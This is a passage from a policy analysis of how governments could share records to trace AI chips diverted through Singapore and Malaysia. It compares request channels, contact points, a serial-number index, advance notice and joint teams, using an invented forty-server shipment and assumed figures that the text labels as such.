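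A government can reduce this risk for its companies by requiring the records under its own law. A Malaysian operator that reports its chips to Malaysia's trade ministry is obeying a Malaysian rule, which is harder to describe as helping the United States. The ministry could then decide what to send abroad. China might still object, but it would have to complain to the Malaysian government instead of suing one operator.

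### Why one-sided exchanges break down

Answering a request for information takes time and carries political risk, and most of the benefit goes to the government that asked. Countries still help each other because they expect to need help later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued more generally in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that two parties can cooperate without anyone to enforce a deal if they are likely to meet again.

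Suppose that answering a request takes 10 days of staff time and saves the other country 40. Singapore and the United States each send one request a year, so each gains 30 days. If Singapore refuses once and the United States stops helping in return, Singapore saves 10 days now and loses 30 in each later year that the exchange would have lasted. Let *p* be the chance each year that the exchange would have continued into the next. Singapore does better by answering if

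30 × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > 10

This is true whenever *p* is above 25%. Two governments with close trade ties would normally expect a much higher chance than that.

If the United States instead sends ten requests a year and Singapore still sends one, Singapore spends 100 days answering requests and saves 40, so it loses 60 days every year, however long the relationship lasts. It has no reason to keep answering unless it gets something else in return.

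Exchanges between financial intelligence units are more balanced. Singapore's unit sends about five requests for every six it receives, which may help explain why both sides answer most of them. But that ratio covers all its partners, so its exchange with any one country could still be lopsided.

Chip tracing can be reciprocal. The United States wants to know where servers went after they reached South-East Asia, Singapore wants suppliers' records, and Malaysia wants importers' names. But in the Megaspeed case, the United States got its site visit and an interview in June 2025, and two weeks later Singapore, by its own account, was still waiting for most of the help it had requested. The United States has not published a list of what it supplied, so the exchange may have been less uneven than that account suggests.

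Governments may also withhold information because the office that has to answer a request does not benefit from doing so. If Singapore's police spend a month answering a request from BIS, a Singaporean cloud company may get its chips sooner, but the police do not benefit. A request can therefore stall with the police even when the country as a whole would gain from answering it.

Delays can also look like refusals. The US office that handles legal assistance has had a long backlog, so a request may go unanswered because nobody has read it. A government that retaliates against every delay can end a useful exchange by mistake. A dated receipt and the name of a responsible official would help the requesting government tell a backlog from a refusal.

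### What can make an answer worthwhile

Faster or easier access to chips is the most valuable thing the United States can offer. In November 2025 it authorised large sales of Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements. This gave BIS a right to information before the chips left. But the public record doesn't show how complete the companies' reports have been, and a buyer's promise to report doesn't secure help from its country's customs service.

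Giving feedback takes far fewer resources. Foreign police keep sending gun trace requests to the United States even though only about a quarter identify an American buyer, presumably because some lead to arrests. BIS could similarly tell host governments the result of each end-use check. Malaysian officials, for example, could then inspect a reseller that had failed, and would know that their help arranging the visit had been useful.

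Technical help is more useful to a country that lacks the staff or equipment to find the chips than to one that is unwilling to share what it finds. The US State Department has long trained foreign customs officers to recognise controlled goods. Training could help an officer in Kuala Lumpur tell an AI server from an ordinary one, but it wouldn't give the officer's superiors a reason to share the finding.

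Credit and money can matter to the agencies that do the work. The US joint statement on Megaspeed praised the commerce secretary and the attorney general by name but mentioned Singaporean officers only as participants in the June 2025 visit. It could easily have named the Singapore police as partners. US law also allows the government to share forfeited assets with countries that helped in a case, which could repay some of the cost of a long investigation. These inducements are common in other areas of law enforcement, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the wider relationship between two countries.

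### Whether licence threats produce cooperation

Some supporters of stricter controls expect transit states to cooperate once they risk losing access to chips. The best older example is the United Arab Emirates, a major transit point for goods going to Iran. In February 2007, BIS proposed a category of "destinations of diversion concern" that would face tighter licensing. The Emirates passed their first export-control law that August, and BIS never adopted the category.

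The dates in the chip cases give the theory only partial support.

| Date | What the country did | US policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore opened its server investigation | A rule limiting chip exports to most countries was due to take effect in May |
| June 2025 | Singapore allowed the BIS visit to Megaspeed | The US had dropped that rule |
| July 2025 | Malaysia began requiring export permits | Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported a draft US rule aimed at Malaysia and Thailand |
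| June and October 2026 | Malaysia seized 102 servers | Most sales to Malaysian buyers needed no US licence |
| 12 November 2026 | Malaysia said it was considering a monitoring law | The industry expected new US controls |
| 17 to 24 November 2026 | Singapore offered to facilitate more checks, and Malaysia told operators to drop the blacklisted companies | The US had announced the licence rule on 16 November |

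Malaysia's permit rule is the strongest evidence that the threat of new controls worked. It came soon after the Bloomberg report and gave officers a legal basis for later seizures. But Malaysia had been facing smuggling allegations for months, and a government can draft such a rule well before announcing it. The steps in November 2026 followed both the threat and a public scandal, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which mattered more.

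Singapore's record suggests that cooperation doesn't depend on the threat of US export restrictions. Singapore opened its investigation without a foreign request and allowed the Megaspeed visit after the earlier US rule was no longer in place. Officials may still have feared another rule, but they had no specific licence requirement to avoid at that point. Threatening Singapore also couldn't have produced the Super Micro records, because it was the United States that had not supplied them.

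Threats also seem more likely to get governments to pass laws and make announcements than to share specific records. A minister can announce a permit rule in a day and show it to Washington. Giving Washington the name of a local company that may have smuggled chips is less attractive, because it also admits that smuggling may have happened in the country. Malaysia's seizures are the best counterexample, but its customs service published them without naming the origin or destination.

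A threat also works only if the other government believes that cooperation will make a difference. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises Washington for changing its policy too often. The Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's chip-export rule in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200, while Congress pushed for tighter ones. A country that angered China by blocking H200s could have seen the United States approve sales of the same chip a few months later.

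The licence requirement is now in force, so Washington can no longer use the prospect of it to get help from the five countries it covers. It can still offer faster approvals or an exemption in return for specific information. Singapore has a reason to accept such a deal, because its buyers would benefit from any arrangement that shortened the wait for a licence. On 17 November 2026, Teo and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology.

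## Five designs applied to the same shipment

Governments could share their records of a chip shipment in at least five ways. They could ask one country at a time, set up a network of contact points, build a searchable index, give notice before goods move, or run a permanent joint team. This section compares these designs by applying each to the same invented shipment. The delays and response rates come from published figures where those exist and are marked "assumed" where they don't.

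### An invented shipment of forty servers

A builder in Taiwan sells 40 eight-chip servers to a distributor in Singapore for $16 million. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Malaysia, which has secretly promised them to a buyer in a fourth jurisdiction. Under the November 2026 rule, each sale needs a US licence. The distributor gets the second licence because the reseller names a data centre in Johor as the end user. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes tracking every AI chip through licences, warns that a facility in Singapore could similarly obtain chips under a valid licence and then reroute them.

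| Day | What happens (all invented) |
|---|---|
| 1 | The servers fly from Taiwan to Singapore |
| 5 | They fly on to Kuala Lumpur and enter a warehouse in the airport's free zone |
| 8 | An anonymous caller tells Singapore police that the Johor data centre is an empty building |
| 16 | The servers leave Malaysia for the fourth place as "computer parts", without a Malaysian permit |

The anonymous call is realistic. Singapore's 2025 server-fraud case began with one, and the caller did not represent any government, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*.

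Singapore has eight days to get the servers stopped. To reconstruct the whole chain, it needs answers from three other places. Taiwan can find out what the builder shipped and what the buyer promised, Malaysia can find out where the servers are, and the fourth place can find out who received them. Singapore can't ask the fourth place until it knows which place that is.

### How long the answers take

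If Singapore asks one country at a time, the delays add up:

Total time = sum over all hops of (preparation + queue + execution)

Preparation is the time Singapore takes to write the request. The queue is the time the request waits before someone in the other country starts on it, and execution is the time that person takes to find the answer. If Singapore asks everyone at once, only the slowest country matters:

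Total time = lookup time + slowest answer

Singapore uses the lookup to find out whom to ask. With a computer index it takes minutes, so the table below counts it as zero. Published figures rarely separate the queue from the execution, so the table combines the two.

| Kind of request | Preparation (assumed) | Queue and execution | Three countries in turn | Taiwan and Malaysia together, then the fourth place | All three at once |
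|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent request between financial intelligence units | 1 day | 7 days, Singapore's own limit | 24 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| Customs request | 5 days | 90 days, the WTO target | 285 days | 190 days | 95 days |
| Formal legal assistance | 14 days | 70 days, Singapore's average for complex requests | 252 days | 168 days | 84 days |

The table assumes that all three countries are equally fast. Formal assistance looks quicker than a customs request only because its 70 days are Singapore's average for requests it finished answering, while the 90 days for a customs request are a target. The real wait for formal assistance could be far longer. Canada's requests to other countries took 20 months on average, and three such requests made one after another would take five years.

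Singapore can save a third of the time without any new institution by writing to Taiwan and Malaysia on the same day. It can save another third only if it knows the fourth place at the start.

Asking more countries at once also tends to lengthen the wait for the last answer. If each country has a 90% chance of answering within a day (assumed), all three will do so 73% of the time. With ten countries, that falls to 35%. Investigators should therefore act on the first useful answer.

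Stopping the servers depends on how soon a Malaysian customs officer reads the request, because the officer can look for the crates before answering Singapore. If a customs request waits in a queue for 60 of its 90 days (assumed), the officer reads it 65 days after the tip, when the servers have been gone for eight weeks. If Singapore writes the request in one day and the officer reads it two days later, five days remain before the servers leave. Giving one desk the job of reading urgent messages would therefore do more to stop the shipment than making every later search faster.

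### How often the whole chain comes back

Fast answers don't help if some countries never send one. If each of *n* hops answers independently with probability *r*, the chance of recovering the whole chain is

*r* to the power *n*

Foreign financial intelligence units answered 86% of the requests that Singapore's unit sent them from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, Singapore would get all three answers 64% of the time.

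| Chance that each hop answers | Where the figure comes from | Three hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Singapore's unit, answering others | 91% | 86% |
| 86% | Other units, answering Singapore | 64% | 47% |
| 73% | Formal requests to Singapore that it did not decline and the sender did not drop | 39% | 21% |
| 50% | Assumed | 13% | 3% |

The five-hop column shows what a smuggler gains by adding two more countries to the route. These figures are also optimistic, because an answer may leave out the one document the trace needs.

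The first of the formula's two weaknesses is that it assumes every place is equally likely to answer. If the fourth place is mainland China, and we assume a 5% chance that it helps, the chance of recovering the whole chain is 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.05, or about 4%. Singapore would still have a 74% chance of getting answers from both Taiwan and Malaysia, and those two answers are enough to find the servers before they leave.

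The hops also aren't independent. If relations between two governments sour, several agencies may stop answering at the same time.

Keeping a second copy of each record makes the chain much easier to recover. For example, the builder in Taiwan and BIS in Washington would both have a statement about the end user. If Singapore could get each link from either of two independent sources, and each source answered 86% of the time, it would recover a link 98% of the time and the whole three-hop chain 94% of the time. With a 50% answer rate, the chance of recovering the whole chain would rise from 13% to 42%. A second copy doesn't help if the same person put the same false information in both.

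### Running the designs

**One-by-one requests.** Singapore would probably miss the flight, for the reasons above. The real fraud case moved at a similar pace. Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025, and in June they told the court that police needed more time, partly to get responses from overseas. The court adjourned the case until 22 August, Yong reported for Reuters. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* values the servers at over $390 million and notes that Singapore had asked both the United States and Malaysia for help.

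The advantage of one-by-one requests is that Singapore can send them to any government. If it uses the formal procedure, a court can also use the reply.

**Contact points.** Each member keeps a desk open day and night, with secure messaging and the authority to call its own customs, police and export-control offices. Singapore writes to the Malaysian desk on day 8, and Malaysian customs hears about the reseller the same day (assumed). Officers then have a week to find the crates. The network could still have worked if the servers had been due to leave two days after the tip, but any ordinary customs request would have been too slow.

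A contact point can only pass on a suspicion that somebody already has, so without the anonymous call, nobody would use the network and the servers would leave.

**A hit/no-hit index.** Members list serial numbers and companies in an index that works like the name searches between European financial intelligence units. A hit also tells the searcher whom to contact. On day 8, Singapore would learn little about the route from the index, since the distributor's papers already point to Taiwan and Malaysia. But it could learn that BIS had an open file on the reseller. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore did not learn of such a file until June 2025.

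The index would be more useful at Kuala Lumpur airport. An officer who opens a crate of "computer parts" for any reason, even without a tip, could scan one label and learn that the server is supposed to be in Johor. The same lookup would work months later if a serial number turned up in a loan filing or a repair shop.

The index's usefulness depends on who supplies the records. Belfield suggests that an allied registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would cover many of the largest buyers, but here it would record only Nvidia's sale to the Taiwanese builder. The builder, the distributor and the reseller would also have to report to capture the later sales. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central, tamper-resistant database of ownership history, declared use and transfers across borders.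 States could learn more from such a database than from an index, but so could a thief.

**Advance notice.** Singapore tells Malaysia about the sale five working days before the servers fly, as exporters of drug precursors do in some countries. Malaysia gets the reseller's name and the Johor address about ten days before the anonymous call. Only this design of the five lets Malaysia object before the servers arrive.

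Malaysia would object only if an official read the notice and realised that the data centre was an empty building. Governments have viewed 85% of the notices in the precursor system. At that rate, and assuming that half of the officials who read this notice would spot the problem, Malaysia would object 43% of the time. The figure would rise to 68% if officials checked every address against a map of working data centres and caught 80% of the false ones, and fall to 17% if they only glanced at the form and caught 20%.

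Requiring notice before the servers leave Malaysia would achieve much less, because a reseller that declares servers as "computer parts" won't file a notice. Customs could legally hold the crates because the notice was missing, but Malaysia's permit rule already lets it do that.

The workload looks manageable. Taiwan recorded $3.6 billion of graphics-processor exports to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025. At that rate, and assuming an average consignment is worth $1 million, there would be about 14,400 notices a year, less than half the volume of the whole precursor system. Assuming each notice takes 20 minutes, three full-time officials could read them all.

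**A standing joint team** of investigators from Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United States works on chip diversion all year. If the team already knows the reseller, a Malaysian member can call the airport within the hour. If not, the team depends on the same tip as everyone else. After the seizure, this is the strongest of the five designs, because each member can collect evidence at home in the form that the others' courts require.

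The Republic of Agora (2024) published a proposal for regional units like this, staffed by a few BIS experts and officers on loan from national customs services. Such a team could also run undercover operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that national authorities pose as buyers or sellers of smuggled chips and that they may share what they learn with international verifiers. A team of twelve would cost perhaps $1.8 million a year and handle ten large cases (both figures are assumed). That is a small cost compared with a $16 million shipment, but most shipments would go unwatched.

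| Design | Earliest window it can meet | Value in court | Places outside the group | False alarms | Yearly cost (assumed) | Company data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-by-one requests | Usually prosecution | High if formal | Reaches any government willing to answer | Few | No new system | One case at a time |
| Contact points | Transit, after a tip | Low; mostly leads | No desk to call | Few; a person judges each message | $1.5 million for three desks of five people | One case at a time |
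| Index | Transit, if an officer searches | Low; points to the file | No records from them | Many, from similar names | A few million dollars, plus the cost of building it | A great deal, if the list leaks |
| Advance notice | Before the goods leave | Medium; may document a lie | Could receive notices, but may ignore them | Many routine objections | $0.3 million for readers in one country | Every lawful sale |
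| Joint team | Transit, for known networks | High | No member to collect evidence | Few | $1.8 million | Whole files, but few readers |

India Gazette's *Excited to partner India* reports that in June 2026 the US State Department committed $50 million to PaxPass, a more ambitious platform for AI goods that partner countries ship through Panama. It is meant to combine cargo checks and automated risk assessment with faster, pre-approved processing for trusted shipments. The faster processing gives honest companies a reason to supply good data, which an index of serial numbers would also need. But Panama isn't on the main routes allegedly used to divert chips.

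### A layered design

Governments can combine these designs, which complement each other. A sensible combination starts with a quick search that reveals little, then requires more information and proof at each later step. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar order for location checks, with cheap remote signals first and site visits when something looks wrong.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | What they need |
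|---|---|---|---|
| Search the index | An authorised officer | Result within a minute | A case number and a reason |
| Send a request | Contact points in both countries | Receipt within 2 hours; answer from existing files within 24 | A hit or a written suspicion |
| Hold the goods | Customs where the goods are | 72 hours; a senior official may extend it once, to 7 days | A serial-number mismatch, or a name match plus a second warning sign, and a ground in local law |
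| Preserve records | Police or prosecutors in each country | Order sent the same day; 90 days, renewable | A list of companies and records |
| Obtain formal evidence | Prosecutors and central authorities | Request within 30 days of the hold; a status report every month | Whatever the treaty or local law requires |

These deadlines are proposals, though some have precedents. The US gun-tracing system gives companies 24 hours to answer, and European rules will give financial intelligence units one working day for urgent requests.

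In the invented case, Singapore searches the index and writes to Malaysia on the morning of day 8. Malaysian customs looks up the reseller's recent consignments and finds the warehouse on day 9. It places a hold, opens a crate and scans the labels. The numbers on them belong to servers that should be in Johor, and the reseller has no export permit, so by day 12 Malaysia can seize the servers under its own law. The booking for the next flight also identifies the fourth place, without anyone having to send that place a request.

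Singapore then formally asks Taiwan for the builder's correspondence. If it sends the request on day 39 and Taiwan takes 70 days, the correspondence arrives on day 109. The hold makes even a two-year wait much less damaging, because the servers stay in a customs warehouse and the police already have copies of the airport's camera footage.

The design fails if Malaysia has no legal ground to hold the shipment. That could have happened before the July 2025 permit rule if the servers leaving the country were truthfully declared. Every transit state that joins therefore needs either a permit rule or a law that allows a short hold at a partner's request.

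### What the index should contain

The index needs few fields, and a searcher should see only some of them.

| Field | Purpose | Visible in a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Server and board serial numbers | Identify the hardware, even after someone removes the boards | Hit or no hit |
| Company name in Latin and local script, and registration number | Identify the companies | Hit or no hit |
| Status: lawful transfer, missing, seized or under inquiry | Separate ordinary sales from warnings | Only "lawful", "missing" or "seized" |
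| Registered country and city | Let an airport officer spot a server in the wrong place | Yes, for a serial-number search |
| Seller, buyer and date of transfer | Find the last known holder | No |
| Air waybill and permit or licence number | Find the crate and check the permission | No |
| Office that made the entry, and its contact point | Tell the searcher whom to ask | Yes |
| Expiry date | Remove old suspicions | No |

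The status field keeps officers from treating a hit alone as grounds for suspicion. If the index lists every lawful server, almost every search will produce a hit. An officer should become suspicious when the server is in the wrong place or someone has reported it missing.

A search on a company under inquiry should return only the name of the office to call. That office can then decide how much to reveal. An entry about an inquiry should expire after twelve months unless an official renews it and gives a reason.

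The index should leave out prices, the names of a data centre's customers and what they use the chips for, because none of this helps a customs officer find a crate.

Only named officers in customs, export-control, police and financial intelligence units should have access. The system should log every search and cap how many each person can make a day. Staff who promote trade or investment should have no access, even if they work in the same ministry as export-control officials, as they do in Malaysia's trade ministry.

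### False matches and delayed trade

An index will sometimes stop lawful shipments. Suppose 10,000 AI-server shipments pass through the member countries each year, and the index flags 90% of the diverted ones and 2% of the lawful ones. The flags' usefulness then depends on how common diversion is, which no government has measured.

| Share of consignments diverted (assumed) | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
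|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |

At 1%, customs would hold two lawful consignments for every diverted one. The layered design therefore requires a second warning sign before a name match can lead to a hold, such as a sharp drop in declared value or a buyer with no data centre. Assuming the second sign appears in 80% of the diverted cases and 10% of the false ones, 72 correct flags and about 20 false ones would remain, so 78% of the holds would be justified. However, 18 diverted consignments that the index had flagged would get through.

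Assuming an operator could rent out each accelerator for $2 an hour, a one-day hold on a lawful shipment of forty servers costs it about $15,400. If every consignment were that large, 20 mistaken three-day holds a year would cost companies less than $1 million in total, while 198 would cost about $9 million. Governments could reasonably pay compensation when a hold lasts longer than 72 hours and officials find nothing. That would also discourage officials from extending holds out of caution.

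### Leaks and commercial misuse

If the index were stolen, smugglers would learn which companies governments suspect, and a server builder could learn how many machines its rival had sold in Malaysia. Leaving out prices would make the index less useful to competitors, but they could still learn a lot by counting serial numbers. Each country should therefore store its own detailed records, as some US gun makers do for firearm traces, and the shared server should hold only the data needed for matching.

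Audits can catch officials who search for private reasons. If auditors check a random 5% of searches, they have a 92% chance of sampling at least one improper search by an official who makes 50, and a 40% chance if the official makes only ten. Auditors can also plant invented companies and serial numbers. Nobody has an honest reason to look these up, so a search for one, or its appearance outside the system, would point to a leak. An auditor from another member country should check the searches, because a ministry has little interest in exposing its own staff.

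Companies may also fear that intelligence agencies will use the data for other purposes. Chung, who proposes placing intelligence analysts inside BIS, discusses this concern and suggests keeping companies' compliance reports separate from intelligence tasking, with inspectors general or other independent reviewers checking that the separation holds. A shared index would need the same protection in every member country, since one careless member could expose companies in all of them.

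The harder worry is that a government could use holds to slow foreign competitors. The US government has an interest in American cloud companies doing well in South-East Asia, and the November rule already exempts them from the licence requirement. Publishing the number and length of holds, broken down by the company's home country, would make favouritism easier to spot. A company should also have the right to correct a wrong entry, and to learn after a year that officials had searched for it, unless a court agrees to keep the search secret.

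The other statistics should show whether the system works. Each member should publish the number of searches, hits and false matches every quarter, along with the median and the slowest tenth of its response times, including requests that are still open. The members should also publish how many holds led to a seizure and how many formal requests followed. A country that answers slowly would then have to explain the delays to its partners.

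### Countries that stay outside

Smugglers can route chips through a country that doesn't take part. If the Malaysian reseller moved to Vietnam and Vietnam stayed out, Singapore would have no desk to call there. The members would still know which company had the servers last. Belfield suggests holding that company responsible if a chip goes missing, which would give the Singapore distributor a strong reason to check its Vietnamese buyer. Members could also require advance notice of every sale to a non-member, and refuse the sale if the buyer can't show a working data centre.

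This design can push smuggling onto longer, more expensive routes, but it cannot recover servers that have reached mainland China. The last member on the route is therefore the most important, and the design would achieve little without Malaysia.

The existing groups have the wrong members for this route. Pax Silica is a US-led group on AI supply chains. The seven signatories of its first, non-binding declaration include Singapore but not Taiwan or Malaysia (Ng, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, 2025). In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed another declaration, which treats protecting technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S.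 and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). One of those groups could draft the data fields for an index, which countries outside Pax Silica could also adopt.

Allied cooperation depends on enforcement capacity and willingness to act as well as legal power. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that US allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List but can generally introduce some controls on advanced chips. *Washington needs allies*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, adds that cooperation is hard to sustain when allied companies depend on Chinese customers.

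Belfield accepts that a chip agreement could seem to divide countries unfairly into those allowed to have the technology and those that aren't. Equal search rights would answer part of that complaint. If Malaysia had to list its importers but couldn't search American records, it would only be gathering information for the United States. The right to look up any server that entered its territory would give it the importers' names it asked for in December 2026.

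A trial could begin with contact points in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United States, and cover only the newest chips. The four governments could send each other planted test requests and measure response times before building an index. If Malaysian officials can't answer a test request within a day, a faster search tool won't help with the next shipment.
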